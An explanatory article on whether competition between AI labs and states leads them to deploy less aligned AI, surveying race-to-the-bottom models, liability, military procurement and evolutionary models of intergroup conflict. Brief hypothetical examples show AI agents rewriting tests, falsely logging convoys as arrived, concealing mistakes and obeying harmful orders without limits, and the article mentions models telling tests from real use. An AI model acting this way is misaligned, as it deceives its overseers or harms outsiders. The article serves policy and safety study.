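# Does competition between labs and states favour tolerating less aligned AI systems?

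## What counts as tolerating a less aligned AI system

Companies that build AI compete for customers, investors and staff, and states compete for the economic and military advantages the technology may bring. For about a decade, researchers who study the risks of AI have asked whether this rivalry leads companies and governments to deploy systems they would hold back if they had no close rivals. Their answers differ partly because "less aligned" can describe either a system that ignores what its owner wants or one that does whatever its owner wants, no matter whom it harms. A competitor may have good reason to want the second kind of system but has little reason to want the first.

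### Alignment, and whose intentions count

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers and operators intend, by means they would accept. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an aligned AI more briefly as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Christiano compares it to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. The assistant may misjudge what the employer would want, or do the job badly, and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns what the assistant is trying to do.

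Describing an AI system as "trying" to do something implies that it has goals, and scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), much current research therefore uses a less demanding working definition of alignment, that the AI "behaves as intended".

The meaning of "alignment" varies a good deal, including whose intentions a system is supposed to follow. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, found three ideals: a system that reliably carries out the tasks people give it, a system that does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, and a system that does not steer the world towards ends people never chose. They argue that progress on one can set back another. For example, a model that makes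 up fewer facts is more reliable, but someone who fears an AI takeover may object to any gain in competence that comes without extra safeguards. The definition of misalignment in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the intentions a system flouts are those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

An AI that helps its owner cheat the public is misaligned on that last reading, but may be perfectly aligned on Christiano's. His narrow reading suits a question about competition better, because the competitor decides what to deploy, and a fault that hurts the competitor gives it very different incentives from harm to strangers.

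### Disobedience and obedience without limits

A misaligned system, in the narrow sense, pursues goals or uses means that its own operators did not intend, and the first people it harms are on its own side. Suppose a software company tells a coding agent (an AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent quietly rewrites the tests. Or suppose an army asks a planning system to get supply convoys in on time, and the system logs late convoys as arrived.

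A weakly constrained system does what its operators ask, with few refusals or built-in limits, whatever the effect on outsiders. To its operators, the system is working correctly even when it harms others. For example, a company might tell its marketing agent to ruin a competitor, and the agent would post ten thousand fake complaints. An army officer might ask a targeting system for targets in a district, and the system would return a strike list without checking for hospitals or asking for a second person's approval.

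Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a similar distinction for hypothetical future systems that surpass people at almost all intellectual work. Such a system may take power for itself if it departs from its designers' goals, but if it keeps to them, it serves whatever goals its controllers have, including malicious ones. They see a tradeoff between these dangers, because a would-be dictator needs a system that follows instructions, and a technique that makes a system more obedient therefore also makes it more useful to him. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of misuse in this way, though they allow that other methods could in principle avoid it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) makes a related argument about present methods, which it calls "purpose-agnostic" because whoever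 sets the target decides what the system serves.

A system can therefore have either of these two faults, both or neither, and a developer can reduce one while making the other worse.

### What tolerating means

An actor tolerates a less aligned AI system when it knowingly deploys the system with a fault or risk that it would reject if it had no rival. For example, a company might find before release that its new agent conceals mistakes in two of every hundred long tasks. Without a competitor, the company would work for three months to reduce that rate, but it releases the agent unchanged because a competitor has announced a launch.

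Small changes to the story would change the verdict. If the company would have accepted two in a hundred without a rival, it is careless, but competition is not the cause. If its tests missed the problem, the company did not knowingly accept it. If a competitor's more honest product leads the company to reduce the figure to one in a hundred, competition has made it less tolerant. The relevant measure is the difference between the risk an actor accepts with a rival and the risk it would accept for the same system without one. This difference can be positive, zero or negative.

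The same test applies to weak constraint, though "tolerating" is a less accurate word here because some actors may want it. An army might want a system that rarely refuses orders even if it had no serious enemy. Competition counts as the cause only if the army would otherwise have insisted on limits.

A rival matters to these decisions because a developer may have to give up speed, money or performance to make a system better aligned. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which credits the idea to Christiano, defines it as the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date, since a safer system may work less well, cost more or arrive later. A developer might give up almost no performance and still lose the market because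 its system arrives too late.

The size of the alignment tax is an empirical question, and the tax may be zero or negative. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports an early measurement. Askell and colleagues compared language models' test scores with and without a prompt that cast the models as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt lowered scores slightly, and the loss did not depend much on model size. But a prompt is a light intervention, and test scores don't measure delay or lost sales. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats the effect on performance of building AI that follows the law as an open question, and raises the possibility of an "alignment subsidy", in which the better-behaved system also works better. Where there is a tax, the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, following Christiano, lists two responses: developers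 can find a way to accept it, for instance by agreeing that all of them will, or researchers can reduce it.

### Why the comparison is hard to observe

No one can observe the same laboratory releasing the same model both with and without a rival. Even assuming "the same system" in both cases is partly unrealistic, since a company without competitors might have raised less money and built something else, or built it years later.

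Outsiders also lack most of the facts. Developers know what safety problems arose while they built a model and how it did on internal tests, but much of this stays undisclosed, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Developers' own knowledge is incomplete too, because tests before release predict real behaviour poorly and some models can tell a test from actual use. A company can therefore release a faulty system in good faith, so an investigator has the difficult job of finding out what it knew and when.

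Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself show that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Intentions are not directly observable either, and after a disaster almost any result can be called "unintended". Großmann proposes judging a system against a target fixed beforehand, much as negligence law judges conduct by what a person could have known at the time. Fixing the standard beforehand would also help in judging toleration. The best evidence would be a record, made before release, of the limit the company had set, the test result, and the reason it gave for going ahead. Without such a record, we cannot tell even from the 2026 incidents in which models entered real systems during tests whether the developers would have taken more care without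 competitors.

It is convenient for a company or ministry to say that its rivals left it no choice but to tolerate a less aligned system, and sometimes this will be true.

Researchers rely on indirect evidence. In a mathematical model, they can hold one competitor fixed by assumption and add or remove its rival. They can do something similar in experiments with volunteers in an artificial race. Records of actual decisions come closest to the conduct in question, but they are the weakest evidence of cause, because a company that drops a safeguard the week after a rival's launch may have had other reasons.

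### The two contests

Broadly, companies compete for money. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, and the leading developers have to earn a profit on that investment. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions. A company that falls behind can lose customers to another leading developer or to cheaper models that anyone can download and run, and it can also lose investors. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) recounts that AI shares fell within days when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development that month.

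Martin thinks the companies see themselves as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, though, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a rival's promise of restraint changes nothing unless something enforces it. If assurance would be enough to make both slow down, the companies are in a coordination game, where each prefers restraint as long as the other shows it. That is a more hopeful position, but outsiders cannot easily tell which game the companies are in.

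States compete for growth, influence and military strength. Bengio and colleagues describe governments that increasingly regard AI as strategically important and may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers, particularly if they believe other countries are not adopting them. A government's beliefs about its rival can matter as much as what the rival does. President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post that Mills quotes, and Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that he has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage.

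Companies and states face different losses if they fall behind. An investor can own shares in two rival companies, an engineer can leave the losing company for the winner, and courts can hold both companies to a contract. A state that falls behind may fear coercion or defeat in war, and no court can reliably compel its rival to keep an agreement. If fear of losing makes actors accept less aligned systems, the effect should be stronger between hostile states than between companies, but this is a conjecture that still needs to be tested.

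Competition between labs and competition between states overlap when a military buys a company's model. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By the end of August 2026, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the department's own AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A buyer with several suppliers can take its business elsewhere when one insists on limits, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon also has a reason to keep switching even without a dispute. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, calls reliance on one model a mistake because the lead changes every month, "maybe every week" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic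 by October*).

Such a sale also splits the system's "own side" into the developer, which trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the military operator, which may want fewer refusals. When they disagree, a refusal is what the developer intended but not what the military wanted. If the developer removes the refusals, the system becomes better aligned with the military and less constrained towards everyone else. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The document is good evidence of what one buyer asked for, but it does not show whether the Pentagon would have asked for the same thing with no foreign rival in mind.

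### The main answers and what divides them

The most familiar answer is that racing rewards developers for cutting safety work, because whoever stops to check may fall behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces this argument to a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues. A related view, from the study of evolution and war, holds that conflict between groups favours aggressive agents, which fight hard for their own side and treat outsiders as enemies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead presents a model in which competition rewards alignment. Businesses that use AI bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally raises the supplier's investment in safety. Some writers argue for accepting a degree of misalignment when the alternative is worse, such as victory for a dangerous rival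 or a perfectly obedient system in the wrong hands. Others hold that restraint is possible if rivals coordinate, and they can cite the joint safety work described in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

Several of these could be true at once, for different faults and different competitors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that competition can push actors into risks they would prefer to avoid, but that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the result, so the effect has to be shown for each setting.

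Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether less aligned agents win more. If an AI that deceives its operators is simply a bad product or a bad weapon, competition should reduce misalignment, though it could still encourage weak constraint. Another question is who bears the losses when a system fails: the developer, the customer or a bystander. The market argument works best when the losses fall on someone who can switch suppliers. People also disagree about whether states at war drop their limits on dangerous weapons or keep some because breaking them invites retaliation, and whether people, and AI models acting for them, take more risk when a rival appears. The last question is whether each side can check what the other is doing. A company that cannot see what its rival is training has little reason to rely on a promise to slow down, and a government in the same position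 has more to lose by trusting its rival.

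## The view that racing rewards cutting safety

When two teams race to build a very powerful AI system, each may cut its precautions a little in response to the other, until both take risks that neither would have taken alone. How far they would go is unclear, because a team that wins with a dangerous system may ruin itself along with everyone else. Researchers have built mathematical models to study this question.

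### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed a model that much of the later work builds on. The paper appeared as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

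A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph.)

μ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Abandoning every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, which rarely changes the result if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but often does if they range from 0 to 0.5.

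Because the disaster harms the winner too, the model fits misaligned systems better than obedient ones that hurt only outsiders. A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, since the model gives it no reward for finishing early. Any risk the teams tolerate when they have rivals is therefore due to competition.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was. Because all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

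Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is ε × es/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en).

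This holds when μ is below en. When μ is en or more, the formula would give a safety level of 1 or above, so every team chooses complete safety.

Safety rises with μ, because cutting safety improves a team's chances less when capability decides most races. It falls with enmity, because a team that dreads its rival's success gains more by overtaking it. A small safety cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many teams there are. But the expected harm from that cut falls as n rises, because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, and a team in a field of five expects to win only one time in five.

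With five teams, μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk drops to 20%.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma that leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, defines a team's expected payoff as its own chance of a safe win plus whatever it gets from a safe win by someone else. For five teams at e = 1, each team's expected payoff is 1/5 × 0.4 = 0.08. If all five kept to complete safety, each could expect 0.2. But even if a team were sure the other four would do so, it would still gain by cutting its own precautions slightly, because each unit of safety given up at first adds 0.5 to its expected payoff and takes away 0.2.

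### What the teams know about one another

A team that knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's can adjust to it. Its equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak teams gamble. When μ is below en − e + 1, the overall risk of disaster is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)),

and when μ is above it, the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

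If everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its margin over the second-placed team, Δ. With enmity e, it chooses Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. When e = 1, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is exactly Δ, the runner-up would have to cut its own to zero, and would win only a certain disaster. With less enmity, the runner-up gives up sooner because it gets something from the leader's success, so the leader can take more care. The overall risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is above e, the risk is that expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

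For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the private formula gives 1 − 4/6, or a third, and the public formula gives 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or five twelfths. With no information the risk is zero, because μ equals en exactly. The same formulas give these risks of disaster at μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
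| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model. A team has no special reason to gamble or hurry if it doesn't know that it is weak, or that it leads with a rival close behind. Public information is usually the most dangerous, although it can be safer than private information when both μ and enmity are low.

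That ranking depends on luck playing no part in the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states instead of n teams. The state with the higher score is more likely to win, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. If one state is half a point ahead, it wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and over 99% of the time when it is 10. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a state has less reason to give up safety for an advantage when luck may cancel it.

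Public information is then safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, because a state that knows it is far behind may stop competing, while one that only fears it is behind may take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, so the United States believed it was losing and built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

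In an extension of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both cut their precautions further.

Enmity matters between states much as it does between teams. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. That seems plausible, but they also mention in a note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose. Rivalry can't explain all of the risk-taking unless it includes momentum left over from the race. They also chose their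 historical cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are better evidence that it can describe real races than that it can predict them.

### More competitors, and a prize not worth winning

In the Armstrong model, each additional competitor increases the risk when capabilities are unknown or public. When capabilities are private, more competitors can raise or lower the risk. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, it is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

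Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give a firmer answer with a different set-up. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety, so spending more on getting there first leaves less for avoiding catastrophe. When the same total budget is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

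They also find that achieving AGI has positive expected value for the firm that achieves it only if the number of firms is below a critical level, but that firms race even above that level. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers makes this less paradoxical. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, that each of two firms loses 3 in a disaster, and that whoever builds AGI causes a disaster 30% of the time. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 from building AGI, so it would not build it. But a firm that stays out while its rival goes ahead expects −0.9. If it enters and wins half the time, it expects 0.35 − 0.9 = −0.55, which is a smaller loss. It would gain from entering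 even if doing so raised the risk of disaster, as long as the risk stayed below 40%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating the decision to deploy as a financial option that a firm can exercise at any time. In its model, firms rush to deploy at an expected loss under certain conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region". Making the shared disaster worse widens this region rather than deterring the firms.

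In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, extra resources lower the chance that AGI proves catastrophic, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed, while above it they raise that chance. A government that limits access to computing power, a policy people often propose on safety grounds, could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. The model gives more support to binding commitments, because if one firm can convince the others that it will go slowly, they have reason to slow down too.

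*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of adding more competitors. In its model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that will threaten all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. Adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. So these models give more support to the claim that a rival makes developers less careful than to the claim that ten rivals are worse than two. Proposals to merge AI companies may therefore not achieve much if they leave two companies racing.

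### When rivals wait for each other

Competitors have a reason to hurry in all of these models, but in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) they also have a reason to wait.

Choi and colleagues model two firms that have each developed an AI system, and compare what the firms do as rivals with what they would do if they coordinated their launches to maximise joint profit. Each firm can launch its system now, or test it for one period and launch it later. The system is unsafe with some probability, and the test may not reveal this. A safe system earns a profit of 1 in each period if the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe system costs the firm damages, after which the firm can withdraw it. The first firm to launch a safe system keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives.

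Suppose the test catches every unsafe system, the probability that a system is unsafe is 0.55, damages are 1, and the firms care equally about both periods. An early launch loses 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, and the firms learn nothing from it that they would not learn from the test, so together they would prefer to wait. But launching first also brings a head start, which is valuable only if both systems prove safe. If the two systems have a correlation of 0.5, that happens about a third of the time.

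The firms' choices depend on the size of the head start. If the first mover would keep 90% of the market, the head start is worth about 0.13, more than the expected loss, and both firms launch early whatever they expect of the other. At 60% it is worth about 0.03, and both wait. At 70% it is worth about 0.065, and each firm launches early only if it expects the other to, because two firms that launch together split the market and each expects to lose only 0.05 in the first period. Choi and colleagues call this last case a race driven by "fear of missing out". It is a coordination game, so a believable assurance that the other firm will wait could stop the race.

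If the two systems are so similar that they share any flaw, and the tests are poor, both firms learn from the first launch whether the technology is safe, but the firm that launched pays for any accident. Each would therefore like the other to go first, and sometimes neither launches early, even though their joint profit would be higher if at least one did. Even when the systems are unrelated, a firm may wait, hoping its rival's product will fail and leave it the whole market.

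Which of these problems is more likely depends on the probability of a flaw. In the main comparison, as systems become more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from launching too early to launching too late, and finally to a point where none would launch early, with or without competition. "Too late" here means too late for the firms' profits, so the delay may be welcome if an accident would do great harm to the public.

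This result holds only if firms can survive accidents and learn from them. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can end the harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for the kind of disaster Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, because there may be no other firm left to learn from it.

### One winner

The incentive to cut safety depends heavily on how badly the losers do. In the Armstrong model, sharing the prize would amount to lowering enmity, and at e = 0 every team chooses complete safety. In Choi and colleagues' example with perfect tests, the early launches disappear if the first mover gets no extra market share. Today's AI companies are somewhere between a shared prize and winner-take-all, since several sell competing models at once, but the leader can use its own models to speed up its research.

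*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without a single winner. Two firms advance their technology, and the risk of a disaster that wipes out both grows as the more advanced firm goes further. A firm can stop for good at any time and keep earning from what it has built, though its profits may shrink if its rival continues. The risk ends once both have stopped.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends, but how far it goes depends on how much the firms gain from being ahead. In one example, two firms stop exactly where a monopolist would if they split the market evenly regardless of what they build, and go further if their profits depend on their relative position. So a race requires some reward for being ahead, even if there is no single winner.

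The outcome changes if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, in which case disaster is certain. If the delay is short, the firms eventually stop, but they go too far by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. Fudenberg and Koh think this helps explain what Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026. Both indicated that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was "very hard" to get.

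In these models, whether information makes a race more dangerous depends on what the competitors learn. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are, so they may see that a small cut in safety would win the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether their rivals have stopped, which makes it safer to stop themselves. An inspector who could confirm a halt without revealing each side's progress would therefore be more useful, in these models, than one who published everything. But if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, quicker news can at first make it more tempting to wait for proof, which can undo an agreement to stop together.

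The assumption of a single winner is easier to defend for states, where the fear is that whoever builds the most advanced AI first could dominate the rest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China would carry three risks. First, a state might lose the race it had helped to start. Second, the race might lead to war by encouraging the automation of nuclear decisions and making each side fear that the balance of power was about to shift. Third, people might lose control of the AI because the pressure to be first would erode safety practice and regulation.

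The models in this section mostly concern loss of control and leave out war. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so rivals may badly misjudge who is ahead. They do not think a full race is inevitable. In their view, China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and an American rush to win could provoke such a race.

They acknowledge doubts about whether anyone could win in this sense. Some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent even against a far superior AI. If these doubts are justified, the prize is smaller than the racers believe. That alone would not slow the race, since states act on what they believe, but it would give governments a good reason to examine the premise more closely.

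### Safety that always costs speed

In Armstrong's model, complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. If it lowered the score by *a* points instead, the same derivation would give s = μ/(aen), so halving *a* would double the level of safety until it reached its maximum. In the example with five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, reducing *a* from 1 to 0.5 would cut the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. If *a* were 0.4 or less, every team would choose complete safety.

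The race to the bottom therefore disappears well before the alignment tax reaches zero. If safety work made systems better, competition would encourage it, at least until the benefits ran out. The evidence on whether aligned systems perform worse is mixed, as a later section discusses, and the answer probably varies by precaution. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it a better product, while holding back a finished model for three months of tests delays its release.

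The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues raises a similar issue because it divides a budget between safety and performance. A research team that works out why its AI model deceives users may improve both, so it makes little sense to assign that spending to only one. Their result applies to spending that serves only one of the two, such as paying for computing power to train a larger model instead of testing the current one.

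### A disaster that strikes everyone

Suppose instead that an unsafe system ruins only the team that built it, and that the other teams get 1 − e whether the system works or not. A team that cuts corners to win then risks ruin when it could have lost the race and still received 1 − e. In the Armstrong model with no information, the equilibrium safety level becomes s = μ/n + 1 − e. For five teams with μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. At e = 1 the risk stays the same, since a losing team gets nothing either way.

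Under this assumption, racing for a prize with negative expected value would make no sense, because a firm could avoid the loss by staying out. Such a race can make sense only if the disaster would also harm bystanders. That may well describe a loss of control over very advanced AI, but it poorly describes a faulty product that bankrupts its maker.

Harm can also fall on outsiders rather than the winner, as it may with a weakly constrained system. Precautions then slow a team down without protecting it, and in the Armstrong model safety drops to zero at any positive level of enmity. The pressure to cut safety is therefore stronger for weak constraint than for misalignment, at least when the owner is not liable for the harm.

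The usual remedy is to make a firm pay for the harm its system causes. Choi and colleagues calculate what damages would give a single firm the same incentives as society. If a system brings the firm a profit of 1, gives consumers a benefit of 2 and would do harm of 30 if it proved unsafe, the firm should pay damages of 10, because it receives a third of the benefits and so should bear a third of the harm. Even with damages set correctly, two competing firms may launch too early, because liability corrects for harm to outsiders but doesn't stop each firm from wanting a head start.

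*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability could deter even the worst disasters, after which there might be no court left to award damages. The same alignment failures that might cause an extreme disaster could also cause smaller ones, and a developer cannot tell beforehand which it would face. A developer afraid of being sued over a survivable accident would therefore hold back a system that might have caused an unsurvivable one. The argument works only if the developer expects someone to enforce the judgment. A company usually has to expect this, but a powerful state does not.

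## The view that conflict between groups favours aggressive agents

Enmity is an assumption in the race models. Some evolutionary theorists have tried to explain it, arguing that fighting between groups can produce individuals who make sacrifices for their own side and attack everyone else. The idea goes back to Darwin, who thought that a tribe whose members would sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. If the same process applied to AI, companies and armies with the most aggressive systems would win and those systems would spread, though most of the mathematical work on the process is about hunter-gatherers.

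### War in a simulated population

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles used a computer simulation to show how a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group and hostility to outsiders could evolve together. They call this combination parochial altruism. It needs explaining because natural selection should work against both traits. Fighting for a group can get a person killed, and hostility to outsiders means doing without their trade and their help in bad years.

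Each simulated person has two invented genes. One determines whether the person is an altruist, who makes sacrifices to help the group, and the other determines whether the person is parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Of the four resulting types, only parochial altruists fight, because parochial people who are not altruists won't risk their lives for the group.

The simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 people, all of them tolerant nonaltruists, and the other types appear by mutation. A companion note, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), describes the steps of each generation, which begins with each group meeting another. The chance that a meeting is peaceful is the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members, and all other meetings are hostile. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the gap between the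 two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Choi and Bowles chose this rule because evenly matched groups of humans and other primates try to avoid damaging fights.

In a war, the group with more fighters wins with probability ½ plus half the gap. Otherwise the war is a draw. Each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14. Each surviving member of a losing group then dies with probability 2.5 times the gap, and children of randomly chosen couples in the winning group move in to fill the empty places.

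After the meeting, the members of each group play a public goods game. Every altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares equally, so only about 0.0008 returns to the altruist who produced it. If the meeting was peaceful, each tolerant person also gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group. People then have children in proportion to their share of the group's total payoff. A child takes each gene from either parent at random, with a small chance of mutation. A quarter of each group moves elsewhere.

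A parochial altruist does badly in peacetime. Suppose a group meets peacefully with another group that is 60% tolerant. Everyone in the first group gets the same share of the public good, and the last column shows what each type gains or loses beyond that share.

| Type | Pays to help own group | Gains from tolerant outsiders | Fights in a war | Extra payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes | −0.010 |
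| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No | +0.006 |
| Parochial nonaltruist | No | No | No | 0 |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | No | Yes | No | +0.016 |

Without war, parochial altruists would therefore have fewer children than anyone else in their group and would almost die out.

Now suppose that parochial altruists make up 50% of one group and 30% of another, and that 40% of the first group and 60% of the second are tolerant. The chance of hostility is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. The groups' shares of parochial altruists differ by 0.2, so the chance of war is 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.152. The stronger group wins 60% of wars, and the other 40% are draws. If it wins, it loses about two of its 26 members. The defeated group loses about one fighter in battle and then half of its remaining members, 13 or 14 people in all. The winners' children take their places.

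On average, this war does little to spread parochialism. Half the people in the two groups together are parochial beforehand. A victory raises that share to about 52%, but only fighters die in a draw, which lowers it to about 47%, so with these odds the expected share stays at about 50%. War has a much bigger effect when the gap between the groups is larger. If fighters made up 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and another tenth of each group were parochial nonaltruists, a defeated group would lose everyone, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. A war would then raise the parochial share from 60% to about 72% on average. Parochial altruism spreads in the simulation mainly through one-sided wars like this, in which the children of a warlike group replace a more peaceful one.

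Over 50,000 generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruists and about 15% are parochial, but only 4% are both, and about a quarter of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people are altruists and about 85% are parochial, two thirds are both, and three quarters of meetings are hostile. The population rarely moves from one state to the other, but when it does, the move can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

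In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population die in war each generation. Archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests a figure more than three times as high for early humans, so the result doesn't depend on an implausible amount of killing. Wars are most common when parochial altruists make up 40% to 70% of the population, because groups then differ more in strength. When nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, groups tend to be evenly matched and fight fewer wars, so a quiet period between them doesn't show that their members have become harmless.

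### Doubts about the model

Choi and Bowles claimed only that if such genes exist, they could have evolved along with war. They also cautioned that drawing conclusions about people today would require adding learning to the model, because teaching and experience can redirect or override parochialism. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic reading implausible, after heavy criticism of its assumptions. The model may still describe culture, if war changes people's preferences within a lifetime or a few generations.

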